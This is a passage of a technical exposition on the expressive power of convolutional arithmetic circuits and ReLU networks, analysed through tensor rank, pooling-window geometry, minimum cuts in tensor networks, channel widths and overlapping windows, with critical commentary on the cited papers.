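Expressiveness affects training accuracy more directly than test accuracy, because a circuit that cannot represent a suitable function cannot fit the training images. Cohen and Shashua report that difficulty fitting the training data, not overfitting, limited the accuracies, so they did not use dropout, a common remedy for overfitting. The gaps in test accuracy therefore mostly reflect gaps in training accuracy, and the experiment provides limited evidence about generalisation.

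The shallow circuit, tried with 64 to 4,096 channels, did not exceed 62% on closedness or 77% on symmetry in either training or testing.

### How far the experiment supports the rank account

The bounds are consistent with the symmetry results. Across the left–right partition, the rank of a square-pooling circuit is at most the width of its last hidden layer, so at most 128 here, while the rank of a mirror-pooling circuit can exceed $2^{256}$.

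However, the task does not require an exponential rank. Suppose that the blob is centred, so that flipping it within its bounding box matches each pixel with its reflection in the image. It belongs to the class "high" if the overlap exceeds some fraction $t$ of its size. The score

$$2\sum_{p}x_p\,x_{p'}-t\sum_{p}(x_p+x_{p'}),$$

where $p$ runs over the 512 pixels of the left half and $p'$ is the reflection of $p$, is positive exactly in that case. Its separation rank across the left–right partition is 513. A square-pooling circuit of width 128 cannot compute this score exactly, but the shortfall is a factor of about four, and another score with a lower rank might make nearly the same decisions. If the blob is off-centre, mirror windows also pair the wrong pixels, because they reflect about the middle of the image.

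Weight sharing offers another explanation for the reversal. In a circuit with shared weights, rearranging the parts of a pooled group leaves the score unchanged. For example, swapping the upper and lower halves of the top-right quadrant in an image of a symmetric blob usually breaks the symmetry, but a square-pooling circuit with shared weights gives both images the same score, at any width. A mirror window retains some information about symmetry, because if it contains an odd number of white pixels, at least one pixel differs from its reflection. Mirror pooling has the same problem with closedness, since swapping a single pixel with its reflection can open or close a hole without changing the score.

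The pooling geometry determines both the rank across each partition and the rearrangements that a weight-sharing circuit cannot detect. Both effects favour the windows that performed best on each task. Training the same circuits with separate weights at every position would help distinguish the two effects, because the rank bounds would still apply but the circuits could detect the rearrangements.

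### The repeats with ReLU networks

Cohen and Shashua then repeated the experiment with more conventional networks, adding a ReLU after every convolution and replacing product pooling first with average pooling and then with max pooling. In both cases the deep networks showed the same reversal as the circuits, with square pooling better on closedness and mirror pooling better on symmetry. The theorem does not cover these networks, so this is evidence that the effect of the windows does not depend on multiplication. It is weaker evidence about rank, since these networks, like the circuits, are unaffected by rearrangement if they share weights.

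The shallow ReLU network with average pooling reached about 58% on closedness and 55% on symmetry, in both training and test accuracy. With max pooling it did no better than chance. Weight sharing alone would explain the max pooling result. Each channel would then assign one value to white pixels and another to black ones, and global max pooling would return the larger of the two. Every image contains both colours, so the output would never change. With average pooling, the network could use only the number of white pixels, so these results are no better a test of limited rank than the shallow circuit's.

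Readers can check the reversal with the code that Cohen and Shashua published. By default, it trains each combination of task and windows once, which takes four runs for the circuits and eight for the ReLU networks, which use two kinds of pooling. According to the instructions, the accuracies may differ slightly from those in the paper, but the geometry that does better on each task should be the same.

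### Choosing windows for a task

To apply the theorem, a designer first states which parts of the input the network has to relate. Cohen and Shashua give the example of a CT scan in which the left and right halves should be symmetric. The relevant pairs are then each position and its reflection, and the relevant partition separates the halves. The designer then chooses windows that join the members of each pair as early as possible. Before training, the designer can check this choice by counting how many of the first windows the partition splits and by using the recursive formula to see whether any large groups remain one-sided.

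New windows can lower the rank across other partitions, which is also worth checking, and it may be enough to change only the first pooling step. In detecting an echo, for example, each sample in a recording of 1,024 might have to be compared with the one 512 places later. With windows of four consecutive samples, the rank between the first and second halves is at most $r_4$. If the first step instead pools samples $t$, $t+256$, $t+512$ and $t+768$, and the later steps pool neighbouring positions as usual, the partition into halves splits all 256 of the first windows, and with two representation functions the rank can reach at least $2^{256}$. The odd–even partition no longer splits any of the first windows, but it splits all 64 groups at the next level, so the rank across it can still reach at least $2^{64}$.

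Windows with gaps are not unusual in practice, and Cohen and colleagues cite several networks that performed better with them or with window shapes learned from data. When nobody knows in advance which regions matter, the input order can also be chosen from the data. If the windows are fixed, the remaining option is to widen the layers that limit the rank across the partition.

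## Finding the channel widths that limit correlation

Designers usually give every layer the same number of channels or make the later layers wider, and Cohen and colleagues note that no firm principle guides the choice. Levine and colleagues derived a principle from the rank across a partition. They draw the circuit as a graph in which channel widths act like the capacities of pipes. The narrowest place between two groups of patches limits the correlation the circuit can model between those groups.

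### The circuit as a tensor network

The state of a system of quantum particles, like the score of a circuit, has a coefficient tensor that is usually too large to store. Physicists therefore describe the state with a *tensor network*, a graph whose nodes are small tensors. Each node has one edge for each mode of its tensor, so a vector has one edge and a matrix has two. An edge between two nodes represents a shared index, which is summed over. An edge with a loose end represents a mode of the large tensor. For example, joining a matrix $B$ to a vector $v$ by one edge gives $\sum_k B_{dk}v_k$, the usual matrix-vector product. Only the edge for $d$ is loose, so this network represents a vector.

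The network for a circuit has two kinds of node. Each 1-by-1 convolution contributes one weight matrix per position, with a row for every output channel and a column for every input channel. Each pooling window contributes a *copy tensor* $\delta$, whose entries are 1 where all the indices are equal and 0 everywhere else. With windows of two positions it has three edges. Joining two of them to lists $a$ and $b$ leaves

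$$\sum_{i,j}\delta_{ijd}\,a_i b_j=a_d b_d,$$

which is the product of the two values in channel $d$, as product pooling requires. The zeros in the copy tensor prevent channel 1 at one position from multiplying channel 2 at the other.

The graph is a tree with $N$ loose edges at the bottom, one for each patch. Every edge has a width, which is the number of values its index can take. The loose edges have width $M$, the edges at the first copy tensors have width $r_0$, those at the next copy tensors have width $r_1$, and so on up the tree. Between two patches in the same first window, for instance, the route is

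$$x_1\overset{M}{\longleftrightarrow}U_1\overset{r_0}{\longleftrightarrow}\delta\overset{r_0}{\longleftrightarrow}U_2\overset{M}{\longleftrightarrow}x_2,$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the weight matrices of the first convolution at the two patches. The tree has no such simple form when windows overlap, because, as Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures*, explain, the circuit then uses the same intermediate values several times.

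### Why a narrow cut limits the rank

A *cut* for the partition $(I,J)$ is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from a patch in $I$ to a patch in $J$. Its weight is the product of the widths of its edges, and the *minimum cut* is the cut with the lowest weight. Levine and colleagues prove that the rank of $[\![A]\!]_{I,J}$ is at most the weight of the minimum cut, whatever values the circuit's parameters take.

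The proof starts from any cut. Removing its edges separates the part of the network attached to $I$ from the part attached to $J$. Summing over all the indices inside the first part turns it into a single array $X$, whose remaining indices belong to the patches in $I$ and to the cut edges. The second part likewise becomes an array $Y$. If the cut consists of two edges with widths 2 and 8, their indices have 16 joint settings, so one index $m$ from 1 to 16 can replace both. In general, $m$ runs up to the weight $W$ of the cut, and

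$$\bigl([\![A]\!]_{I,J}\bigr)_{ab}=\sum_{m=1}^{W}X_{am}Y_{mb}.$$

Each value of $m$ contributes the outer product of a column of $X$ and a row of $Y$, so the matrix is a sum of $W$ matrices of rank at most 1, and its rank is at most $W$. This holds for every cut, so the cut with the smallest $W$ gives the tightest bound.

The circuit that tests whether $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$ has $M=2$, $r_0=2$ and $r_1=1$. Across the halves partition, cutting the single edge of width 1 that joins the left pair to the last copy tensor separates the two halves, so the rank is at most 1. Across the interleaved partition, a cut must break both the route between patches 1 and 2 and the route between patches 3 and 4. Every edge on these routes has width 2, so the minimum cut has weight 4. The ranks of the two matrices, computed earlier from their entries, are exactly 1 and 4.

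### When the rank reaches the bound

Levine and colleagues also prove a lower bound, adapting a theorem on general tensor networks that Cui and colleagues published in 2016. For any integer $p\ge2$, suppose $M$ and every channel width are rounded down to the nearest power of $p$. Then, for almost all weights of the circuit, the rank is at least the weight of the minimum cut for the rounded widths. The best bound comes from the $p$ that makes this minimum cut largest. If $M$ and all the widths are already powers of the same integer, rounding to powers of that integer changes nothing, so the lower bound equals the upper bound and the rank equals the weight of the minimum cut for almost all weights of the circuit.

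When the widths are powers of 2, the proof works by sending bits through the graph. An index with 8 values carries the same information as three bits, so three parallel edges of width 2 can replace an edge of width 8. If the minimum cut after this replacement has $K$ edges, Menger's theorem gives $K$ routes from $I$ to $J$ that share no edge. The weight matrices are chosen to pass the bit on each route unchanged and hold every other bit at a fixed value. The matrix then contains an identity block with $2^K$ rows, one for each setting of the $K$ bits, so its rank is at least $2^K$. The copy tensors complicate this step because they force the indices on their edges to agree. Levine and colleagues show that when the circuit pools in pairs, one can always choose routes that respect this constraint. The same argument about polynomials as in the depth theorem shows that a single suitable choice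 of weights is enough.

In their overview, Cohen and colleagues state that the highest rank equals the minimum cut but omit the condition on the widths, which makes the claim slightly too strong. Levine and colleagues simulated circuits with 16 patches and $M=2$, using four different prime numbers as the widths to stay as far as possible from powers of one integer. They drew random weights and checked all 6,435 ways of splitting the patches into two groups of eight. The rank fell short of the minimum cut in 1,300 of about 2.3 million cases, and never by more than 10%. The minimum cut is therefore a good estimate at this size, though they warn that larger networks might deviate more.

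### Two circuits with sixteen patches

A circuit that pools 16 patches in pairs has four hidden layers, with widths $r_0,r_1,r_2,r_3$ from bottom to top. Across the halves partition, every route from left to right passes through the last copy tensor, so it is enough to cut off the left half. One can do this at any height in the tree. Near the top, a single edge of width $r_3$ connects the left half to the last copy tensor, and just below it, on the other side of a weight matrix, is a single edge of width $r_2$. Further down, the left half has two edges of width $r_1$, four of width $r_0$ and eight of width $M$, each set of which forms a cut. The minimum cut is therefore

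$$W_{\text{halves}}=\min\{r_3,\;r_2,\;r_1^2,\;r_0^4,\;M^8\}.$$

Mixing heights does not help, because all branches at the same height are alike.

Across the interleaved partition, each of the eight first windows contains one patch from $I$ and one from $J$. The eight routes inside these windows have no edges in common, so a cut needs at least one edge from each, and each of those edges has width $M$ or $r_0$. Cutting off all the odd-numbered patches in this way also breaks every longer route. This gives

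$$W_{\text{interleaved}}=\min\{r_0,M\}^{8},$$

or $\min\{r_0,M\}^{N/2}$ for $N$ patches.

The same reasoning applies to partitions that put alternate blocks of patches in $I$ and $J$. The table compares two circuits with $M=4$. One is wide at the top, with widths 2, 2, 8, 8 from bottom to top, and the other is wide at the bottom, with widths 8, 8, 2, 2. $M$ and all the widths are powers of 2, so the minimum cut equals the rank for almost all weights.

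| Length of the alternating blocks | Minimum cut | Widths 2, 2, 8, 8 | Widths 8, 8, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (interleaved) | $\min\{r_0,M\}^8$ | 256 | 65,536 |
| 2 | $\min\{r_1,r_0,M^2\}^4$ | 16 | 4,096 |
| 4 | $\min\{r_2,r_1,r_0^2,M^4\}^2$ | 4 | 4 |
| 8 (halves) | $\min\{r_3,r_2,r_1^2,r_0^4,M^8\}$ | 4 | 2 |

Wide lower layers raise the rank across fine partitions, and wide upper layers raise it across coarse ones. But the first circuit's rank across the halves is only $r_1^2=4$, the maximum possible, even though both upper layers have 8 channels. Each quarter of the input reaches those layers as just two numbers, and two numbers from each of two quarters can form only four independent products.

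The recursive bound of Cohen and Shashua does not account for how few numbers the narrow lower layers pass on. Adapted to pooling in pairs, it gives 8 for the first circuit across the halves, where the true rank is 4, and 65,536 across the interleaved partition, where the true rank is 256.

The ranks in the table assume separate weights at every position. With shared weights, swapping the two quarters of a half does not change the score, and the first circuit's rank across the halves falls from 4 to 3.

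In the interleaved formula for pooling in pairs, the exponent of $r_0$ should be $N/2$, which also agrees with the depth theorem. The preprint by Levine and colleagues, including its April 2017 revision, gives the formula as $\min\{r_0^{N/4},M^{N/2}\}$. For the four-patch circuit, with $r_0=M=2$, that would limit the rank to 2, but the circuit's interleaved matrix is the 4-by-4 identity, which has rank 4. The mistake does not affect their conclusion that short-range relations depend on the lowest layers.

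### Larger windows and the shallow circuit

A window of four positions has a copy tensor with five edges. Suppose a cut goes through two of them, each of width $r_0$. The two indices have $r_0^2$ joint settings, but the copy tensor is zero unless the indices are equal, so the merged index $m$ needs only $r_0$ values for this pair. Levine and colleagues therefore count all cut edges at the same copy tensor as one edge.

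This rule makes no difference with windows of two, because each copy tensor has three edges and one can cut the third instead of the other two. They conclude that for such windows, letting different channels multiply one another during pooling would not increase the ranks the circuit can reach.

With 2-by-2 windows, the rule does matter. A pixel checkerboard puts two patches of every first window in $I$. Cutting those two off costs $r_0$ at the copy tensor or $M^2$ at the loose edges, so the bound is

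$$\min\{r_0,M^2\}^{N/4}=\min\{r_0^{N/4},M^{N/2}\}.$$

The preprint gives this same formula for pooling in pairs, so the exponent may have come from a calculation for 2-by-2 windows. For windows larger than two, Levine and colleagues prove only the upper bound.

A shallow circuit with $Z$ channels is the extreme case, since one copy tensor joins all its patches. With 16 patches, separating the odd-numbered patches from the even-numbered ones requires cutting eight edges of width $Z$. The rule reduces the bound for this partition from $Z^8$ to $Z$, and the bound is also $Z$ for every other partition. This agrees with the limit on the shallow circuit in the depth comparison.

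### An experiment with small and large digits

Levine and colleagues tested how channel widths affect ordinary ReLU networks. They placed a handwritten digit from MNIST at a random position on each black 64-by-64-pixel image, and the networks had to identify the digit. They shrank the digits to 8 by 8 pixels for the local task and enlarged them to 32 by 32 for the global task.

Levine and colleagues based their prediction on the size of the digits. If the alternating blocks of a partition are shorter than a digit, the partition splits the digit wherever it lies, and a network has to relate the parts to recognise the digit. For features of size $D$, they conclude that the layers up to number $\lceil\log_2D\rceil$, counting from zero, matter more than the later ones. These are the layers up to number 3 for the small digits and all six hidden layers for the large ones. For the large digits,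 the topmost layers need the most channels, because everything that passes between distant regions has to go through only one or a few of their edges.

Both networks began with a 3-by-3 convolution with 10 channels. Six hidden layers followed, each with a 1-by-1 convolution, a ReLU and 2-by-2 max pooling, and all the convolutions shared their weights across positions. A number $r$ set the widths of the hidden layers:

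| Network | Hidden widths from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Wide base | $4r,\;4r,\;2r,\;2r,\;r,\;r$ |
| Wide tip | $r,\;r,\;2r,\;2r,\;4r,\;4r$ |

After the first convolution, both have $31r^2+50r$ weights. For $r=10$, that is 3,600. Each task had 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

The wide-base network was clearly more accurate on the small digits, and the wide-tip network on the large ones. As $r$ grew, accuracy rose on both tasks and the gap between the networks narrowed. Levine and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the difficulty of the task relative to the number of weights. The narrowing also fits the idea of a bottleneck, since a layer stops limiting the network once it is wide enough for the task.

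As with the pooling windows, the reversal between the tasks is the most convincing part of the result. However, the wide-base network does more computation with the same number of weights, because lower layers apply their weights at many more positions. For $r=10$, it performs about 3.5 million multiplications per image after the first convolution, compared with about 0.6 million for the wide-tip network. The extra computation may have helped the wide-base network on the small digits, but it cannot explain why the wide-tip network did better on the large digits.

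The results match the direction of the rank bounds but not their size. For circuits with the same widths, $r=10$ and $M=10$, the upper bound across a pixel checkerboard is $40^{1024}$ for the wide base and $10^{1024}$ for the wide tip. The wide tip has the higher bound across the left and right halves of the image, but only by 40 to 10, and across a checkerboard with 16-pixel cells, by a factor of 256. Yet the wide tip was clearly more accurate on the large digits, so the ratio of two ranks is a poor guide to the difference in accuracy.

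The bottlenecks can also be explained without rank. After three pooling steps, one position covers an area as large as a small digit, and the later layers mainly have to pass on which of ten digits it was. A network for small digits therefore needs many channels early and few later, while a network for large digits still has to combine strokes in its later layers. The same layers are bottlenecks under both explanations, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

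### Widening the layer that limits the rank

Once the designer has chosen a partition, as for the pooling windows, standard algorithms for maximum flow in a graph can find the minimum cut quickly, because taking logarithms of the widths turns their product into a sum. The designer then widens the layers that this cut passes through until a different cut becomes the minimum, and repeats the calculation.

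In the 16-patch circuit with widths 2, 2, 8, 8, the cut across the halves goes through the second layer. With one output and separate weights at every position, the circuit has 360 weights. The next table shows the effect of widening different layers.

| Widths | Weights | Rank across the halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8, 8 | 360 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 16, 16 | 816 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 8, 8 | 408 | 8 |
| 2, 4, 8, 8 | 456 | 8 |

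Doubling the widths of the two upper layers more than doubles the number of weights but leaves the rank at 4. Adding one channel to the second layer doubles the rank to 8, although the general lower bound guarantees only 4 because the layer's new width, 3, is not a power of 2. The third and fourth layers then both limit the rank to 8, so widening only one of them would not raise it. For a rank of $R$ across the halves, the formula requires at least $R$ channels in each of the top two layers, $\sqrt R$ in the second and $R^{1/4}$ in the first. For $R=16$, the minimum widths from the first layer to the fourth are 2, 4, 16 and 16.

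A network usually has to relate more than one pair of regions, and widening a layer for one partition uses weights that could have raised the rank across another. For a fixed number of weights, Cohen and colleagues recommend choosing the widths that make the minimum cuts as large as possible for the partitions across which the task requires strong relations. The designer therefore needs to know the length scale of those relations. Levine and colleagues knew it in the digit experiment because they set the size of the digits. They acknowledge that in natural images it may be hard to single out one most important length, and that for data in general the best way to define the relevant correlations is unclear. A designer who expected small digits and chose the wide base would have had the less accurate network for large ones, even with the same number of weights.

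## Adapting the method to ReLU, ordinary pooling and overlapping windows

A circuit only adds and multiplies, so its output can be expanded to give a coefficient tensor. Expressions containing a ReLU or a maximum can't be expanded this way, so in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, Cohen and Shashua describe a network by a table of its outputs and replace the multiplication in the decompositions with whatever operation the network performs.

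### The grid tensor

Choose $M$ example patches $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)}$, called *templates*, and consider every image whose $N$ patches all come from this set. There are $M^N$ such images. The *grid tensor* of a score function $h$ lists its values on them:

$$\mathcal A(h)_{d_1\dots d_N}=h\bigl(x^{(d_1)},\dots,x^{(d_N)}\bigr).$$

For an arithmetic circuit, the grid tensor is the coefficient tensor multiplied in every mode by $F$, the $M$-by-$M$ matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is $f_j(x^{(i)})$. If $F$ is invertible, the two tensors have the same rank across every partition. In the four-patch example $F$ is the identity, so both tensors are the same truth table. Cohen and Shashua prove that some templates make $F$ invertible whenever the representation functions are continuous and linearly independent. For any set of distinct templates, they also find ReLU neurons that make $F$ invertible. If three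 templates have brightness 1, 2 and 3, the neurons $\max\{0,t\}$, $\max\{0,t-1\}$ and $\max\{0,t-2\}$ make $F$ triangular with ones on its diagonal.

For other networks, the rank of the grid tensor is only a lower bound on the separation rank, because a sum of $R$ products still has at most $R$ terms when sampled on a grid. The separation rank itself is of little use with max pooling. A single max-pooling channel can compute $\max\{x,y\}$ for two brightness values, and this function has infinite separation rank, since its table on $n$ evenly spaced values has rank $n$ for every $n$. Only the restriction to $M$ templates keeps the ranks finite, which makes it possible to compare networks.

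### A general operation in place of multiplication

The *activation-pooling operation* $g(a,b)$ applies the activation to two numbers and then pools them. Replacing multiplication with $g$ in the outer product gives a generalised outer product. The table shows the lists $(1,3)$ and $(2,4)$ combined in three ways.

| Network | $g(a,b)$ | Rows of the result | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuit | $ab$ | (2, 4) and (6, 12) | 1 |
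| ReLU, max pooling | $\max\{a,b,0\}$ | (2, 4) and (3, 4) | 2 |
| ReLU, average pooling | $\max\{a,0\}+\max\{b,0\}$ | (3, 5) and (5, 7) | 2 |

The last row uses a sum instead of an average because the next layer's weights can absorb the factor of one half. With this substitution, the shallow network's grid tensor becomes a generalised CP decomposition,

$$\mathcal A(h)=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}a_z\,(Fa^{z,1})\otimes_g\cdots\otimes_g(Fa^{z,N}),$$

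and the deep network's grid tensor becomes a hierarchical Tucker decomposition with the same change. The proof strategy stays the same, but ranks no longer simply multiply at each pooling step, so every bound needs a new argument.

### Covering templates

Some of the results assume that the templates are *covering*, meaning that the scores on images outside the grid do not matter for classification. The assumption holds exactly if each patch is a single grey pixel with 256 levels and there are 256 templates. It is much stronger for larger patches. A 5-by-5 grey patch can take $256^{25}$ values, about $10^{60}$, while $M$ is also the number of channels in the first layer, which is around a hundred in practice. Cohen and Shashua defend the assumption with the same evidence about natural image patches that supports a realistic $M$ for circuits. That evidence shows that a hundred or so templates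 roughly describe most patches, but not that the remaining differences have no effect on a network's decisions.

The lower bounds on the width of shallow networks do not need the assumption. Two networks that compute the same function agree on every grid, so if their tensors differ in rank on any one grid, the networks compute different functions. The assumption matters for claims that a network can compute every function or that a small network can replace a large one.

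### Max pooling: depth helps, but not always

With covering templates, a shallow ReLU network with max pooling is universal. Two channels can single out any one image on the grid. The first always returns 1. The second is 0 at patches that match the chosen image and 1 at patches that don't, so its maximum is 0 only if all patches match. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 for the chosen image and 0 for all others. Repeating this for every image takes $2M^N$ channels and can produce any table of scores.

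A shallow network must be exponentially wide to reproduce some deep networks of this kind. The deep network in the proof resembles the circuit that tests pairs of patches for equality. When the patches are bits, one channel returns the bit and another returns its complement. After max pooling over a pair, the two channels add up to 1 if the bits match and 2 if they don't. Later layers take the maximum over all pairs, so the final score is 1 if every pair matches and 2 otherwise. The interleaved matrix therefore has ones on its diagonal and twos everywhere else, which gives it full rank. For general $M$ and first hidden width $r_0$, the rank is at least $\min\{r_0,M\}^{N/2}$.

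The shallow network's rank is no longer limited to one per channel. A channel returns the larger of two numbers (or 0), its maximum over the odd patches and its maximum over the even patches. The maximum over the odd patches is always one of the $MN/2$ values that the channel assigns to individual odd patches. Rows of the interleaved matrix with the same odd maximum are identical, so one channel contributes a rank of at most $MN/2$. To match the deep network, the shallow one therefore needs

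$$Z\ \ge\ \min\{r_0,M\}^{N/2}\cdot\frac{2}{MN}$$

channels. For 64 bits and $r_0=2$, that is about 67 million, compared with 4.3 billion for circuits. For 64 patches and $M=r_0=100$, it is about $3\times10^{60}$. For four bits the bound is 1, which says nothing.

As with circuits, reproducing the decisions can take far fewer channels than reproducing the scores. A shallow max-pooling network can use two channels for each of the 32 pairs, one returning the larger of the two bits and the other the larger of their opposites, with zero weight on all other patches. Each pair then contributes 1 if its bits match and 2 if they differ. The total is 32 exactly when all pairs match, so 64 channels and a threshold are enough to make every decision correctly.

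The main difference from circuits is that depth efficiency is incomplete. Cohen and Shashua construct weights for which every odd patch has the value 1 in all channels and every even patch has the value 0, whatever the patches contain. Max pooling then always keeps the odd patch's value. At higher levels, the weights are 1 in the left group of each window and 0 in the right, so pooling keeps the left group's value. After a small change to all the weights, pooling still keeps the same side at every step, and the score depends only on the first patch. A shallow network with a single channel can compute that score. The weights that behave this way fill a region of positive volume, so random weights fall in it with positive probability.

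This remains true if the deep network shares its weights across positions, but the construction has to change. One can number the templates and make every channel's value increase with the number. The score then depends only on the highest-numbered template in the image, so one shallow channel is again enough. But weight sharing makes both networks lose their universality, as it does in circuits.

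### How often the rank is high

A "positive probability" can be tiny, and it can shrink quickly as channels are added. For example, max pooling after a ReLU never returns a negative number, so if all the weights in the last hidden convolution are negative, the next ReLU returns 0 everywhere and the score is 0 for every image. With pairwise pooling, separate weights at each position and $r$ channels per layer, that convolution has $2r^2$ weights. If each is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, they are all negative with probability $1/256$ for $r=2$ and about one in 4.3 billion for $r=4$. The total probability of collapse is higher because it can also happen in other ways.

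Cohen and Shashua simulated the distribution of ranks for a small network with $N=8$ patches, $M=3$ templates and three hidden layers. For each of the widths 2, 4 and 8, they drew all weights uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, 1,000 times, and computed the rank of the interleaved matrix for each draw. The highest possible rank is $3^4=81$, and the distribution moved towards it as the width grew.

They attribute the trend to the number of channels in each layer. Every channel combines two random matrices from the layer below, and a random weighted sum over the channels almost always has at least the highest rank among them. With more channels, that highest rank is likely to be larger. A proof would need a rule for how the operation $\max\{a,b,0\}$ changes rank, which they do not have. They expect the probability of depth efficiency to approach 1 as the deep network gets wider. The simulation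 supports this as far as rank is concerned, but eight patches are too few to show depth efficiency itself, because even the full rank of 81 implies only that a shallow network needs at least 7 channels.

### Max pooling removes the caps from narrow layers

The depth result uses the interleaved partition, on which deep circuits also have high ranks. The analyses of pooling windows and channel widths depend just as much on upper bounds. For example, the rank across the halves partition cannot exceed the width of the last hidden layer. These upper bounds do not hold with max pooling.

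Four bits are enough to show this. Let the first hidden layer have two channels. In the left pair, channel 1 has the value 1 or 2 depending on $x_1$, and channel 2 has the value 0 or 2 depending on $x_2$. Each channel is 0 at the other patch, so max pooling passes both values on. The next convolution has one channel, which adds them and gets 1, 2, 3 or 4, a different number for each setting of the pair. If the right pair does the same, the last pooling step returns the larger of the two numbers. The halves matrix is

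$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3&4\\2&2&3&4\\3&3&3&4\\4&4&4&4\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 4. In a circuit with one channel in the last hidden layer, the rank would be at most 1. The construction extends to 64 bits, where two channels per layer are enough to reach a rank of $2^{32}$ across the halves.

Most of that rank has little effect on the scores. For a large matrix of this form, the square of the largest singular value is about 97% of the sum of the squares of all the singular values, so the function's distance from a product is only about 0.19 of its size. Each half passes a single number to the last pooling step, which limits the network in a way the exact rank doesn't reflect. In the experiments with pooling windows and channel widths, ReLU networks with max pooling behaved as the bounds for circuits predict. The exact rank cannot explain this. A measure that uses the singular values might,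 but nobody has proved the corresponding bounds.

### Average pooling: a sum over patches

With average pooling, a shallow ReLU network computes its score by summing one function of each patch. For any partition of the patches into $I$ and $J$, the score is a function of the patches in $I$ plus a function of those in $J$, so the matrix has rank at most 2. This bound holds however many channels the network has, so the network is not universal.

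A deep network does better within its pooling groups, but its last pooling step still adds a function of the left half of the patches to a function of the right half, which limits the rank across the halves partition to 2. Cohen and Shashua prove that the rank across the interleaved partition is at most $2M^{N/4}$, while the matrix has $M^{N/2}$ rows. These networks are not universal either, at any depth or width.

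In this case the theory does help explain the earlier symmetry experiment. With square windows, the last average-pooling step adds up four quadrants, so the rank between the left and right halves of the image is at most 2. That limit does not apply to mirror windows, because every group contains pixels from both sides.

The networks so far apply 1-by-1 convolutions after the first layer. Cohen and Shashua also consider a shallow network whose hidden convolution looks at $w$ by $h$ neighbouring positions. They prove that average pooling still prevents universality if

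$$wh<\frac N2+1-\log_M N.$$

The score is then a sum of $N$ terms, each depending on only $wh$ patches, so its CP rank is at most $N\cdot M^{wh-1}$. Almost all tensors of this size have CP rank at least $M^{N/2}$. With 1,024 patches and $M=100$, the first bound is below the second for windows of up to 22 by 22 positions. If the window covers the whole input, nothing remains to pool, and the network is universal.

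Cohen and Shashua call the failure an inherent property of ReLU networks with average pooling, but they prove it for larger windows only in networks with one hidden layer. In a deep network with overlapping windows, a unit in a late layer can depend on the entire image, so the final average is no longer a sum of functions that each depend on a small region.

### The conjecture that product pooling might win

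Cohen and Shashua also compared the two kinds of network directly. For almost all weights of a deep circuit, a shallow max-pooling network must be exponentially wide to match it, by the same formula as before. A deep max-pooling network with random weights, however, has a positive probability of computing a function that a shallow circuit can compute with one channel. They concluded that circuits gain more from depth, and conjectured that with better training methods circuits, so far overlooked, could become an architecture "provably superior" to ReLU networks.

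The convolutional networks that became standard after 2016 kept ReLU or smoother versions of it, along with max pooling, average pooling or convolutions that skip positions. Their main additions were residual connections and normalisation. This is weak evidence about expressiveness, because the conjecture depended on training methods that had yet to be developed, and networks that multiply many values together are hard to train. Interest in the general idea continues. For example, *Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) builds generic tensors into the convolution kernels to make networks more expressive.

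The theory also gives the conjecture only limited support, because each theorem compares a deep network with a shallow one, and none compares a deep circuit with a deep ReLU network. In the 64-bit example above, the ReLU network uses at most two channels per layer, while a circuit with the same pooling windows would need $2^{32}$ channels in its last hidden layer to reproduce the scores exactly. Circuits therefore cannot be more expressive in every respect, although a much smaller circuit could approximate this function.

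### Overlapping windows

Most convolutions used in practice have overlapping windows. A 3-by-3 filter that moves one position at a time uses each interior value nine times. The coefficient tensor cannot represent the repeated factors this creates, but the grid tensor still works because it contains only the network's outputs.

*On the Expressive Power of Overlapping Architectures of Deep Learning* (Sharir and Shashua, 2017) uses tensor rank to compare circuits with and without overlaps. Each layer in its model applies a separate weight matrix and bias at every position of a window, then multiplies the results. Such a layer can compute the same functions as one with a smaller window if the extra weights are set to 0 and the extra biases to 1, so adding overlaps never removes functions. To show that overlaps add many functions, the paper uses the partition into left and right halves, where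 the rank of a circuit without overlaps is at most the width of its next-to-last layer.

Let the image have $H$ by $H$ positions, and take a layer whose units each see a square more than $H/2$ positions wide. Let $T_R$ be the width of that square, or the smallest width above $H/2$ to which one can shrink it by setting weights to zero, and let $T_S$ be the distance between the squares of neighbouring units. For almost all weights, the rank is at least

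$$D^{\,\left\lfloor\frac{H-T_R}{T_S}+1\right\rfloor\cdot\left\lceil\frac{H}{T_S}\right\rceil},$$

where $D$ is the smallest of $M$, that layer's width and half the narrowest width up to that layer. The proof pairs positions on the left with positions on the right so that one unit sees both members of each pair. It chooses weights that make each pair contribute a nearly diagonal matrix of rank $D$, and the ranks of all the pairs multiply. The exponent is the number of pairs that fit. With $H=32$ and a first layer of 17-by-17 windows that move one step at a time, there are $16\cdot32=512$ pairs, and the rank can reach its maximum, $M^{512}$.

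Windows of that size are rare. For the common pattern of a $B$-by-$B$ convolution followed by 2-by-2 pooling, with at least $2M$ channels per layer, the bound becomes

$$M^{\frac{(2B-1)^2}{2}\left(1+\frac{2B-2}{H}\right)^{-2}}.$$

For $M=64$ and $B=5$, it is at least $64^{20}$ on any image at least 20 positions wide. Two consecutive 3-by-3 convolutions cover a 5-by-5 area, so the same bound holds for networks built from such pairs. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, Sharir and Shashua calculate $32^{98}$. That number applies to a circuit with GoogLeNet's windows and widths rather than to GoogLeNet itself, which uses ReLU and max pooling.

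These numbers are huge, but for a fixed window size they do not grow exponentially with the image. With $B=3$, the exponent approaches 12.5 however large $H$ becomes. In their 2018 paper on entanglement, Levine and colleagues improved on this by counting pairs along the whole boundary between two regions. For a square region $\alpha$ positions wide, with $K$-by-$K$ windows and 2-by-2 pooling after each convolution, the highest entanglement entropy grows at least in proportion to

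$$\min\{\alpha^2,\,K\alpha\}.$$

Entropy is at most the logarithm of the rank, so the highest rank grows exponentially with the length of the boundary. If the network has $L$ convolutions with no pooling between them, $K\alpha$ becomes $LK\alpha$, because $L$ small windows applied in succession act like one window $(K-1)L+1$ positions wide. Once $LK$ exceeds $\alpha$, nearly every position inside the region can be paired with one outside it, and the entropy grows with the region's area. The number of weights needed for this grows only with the square root of the number of positions.

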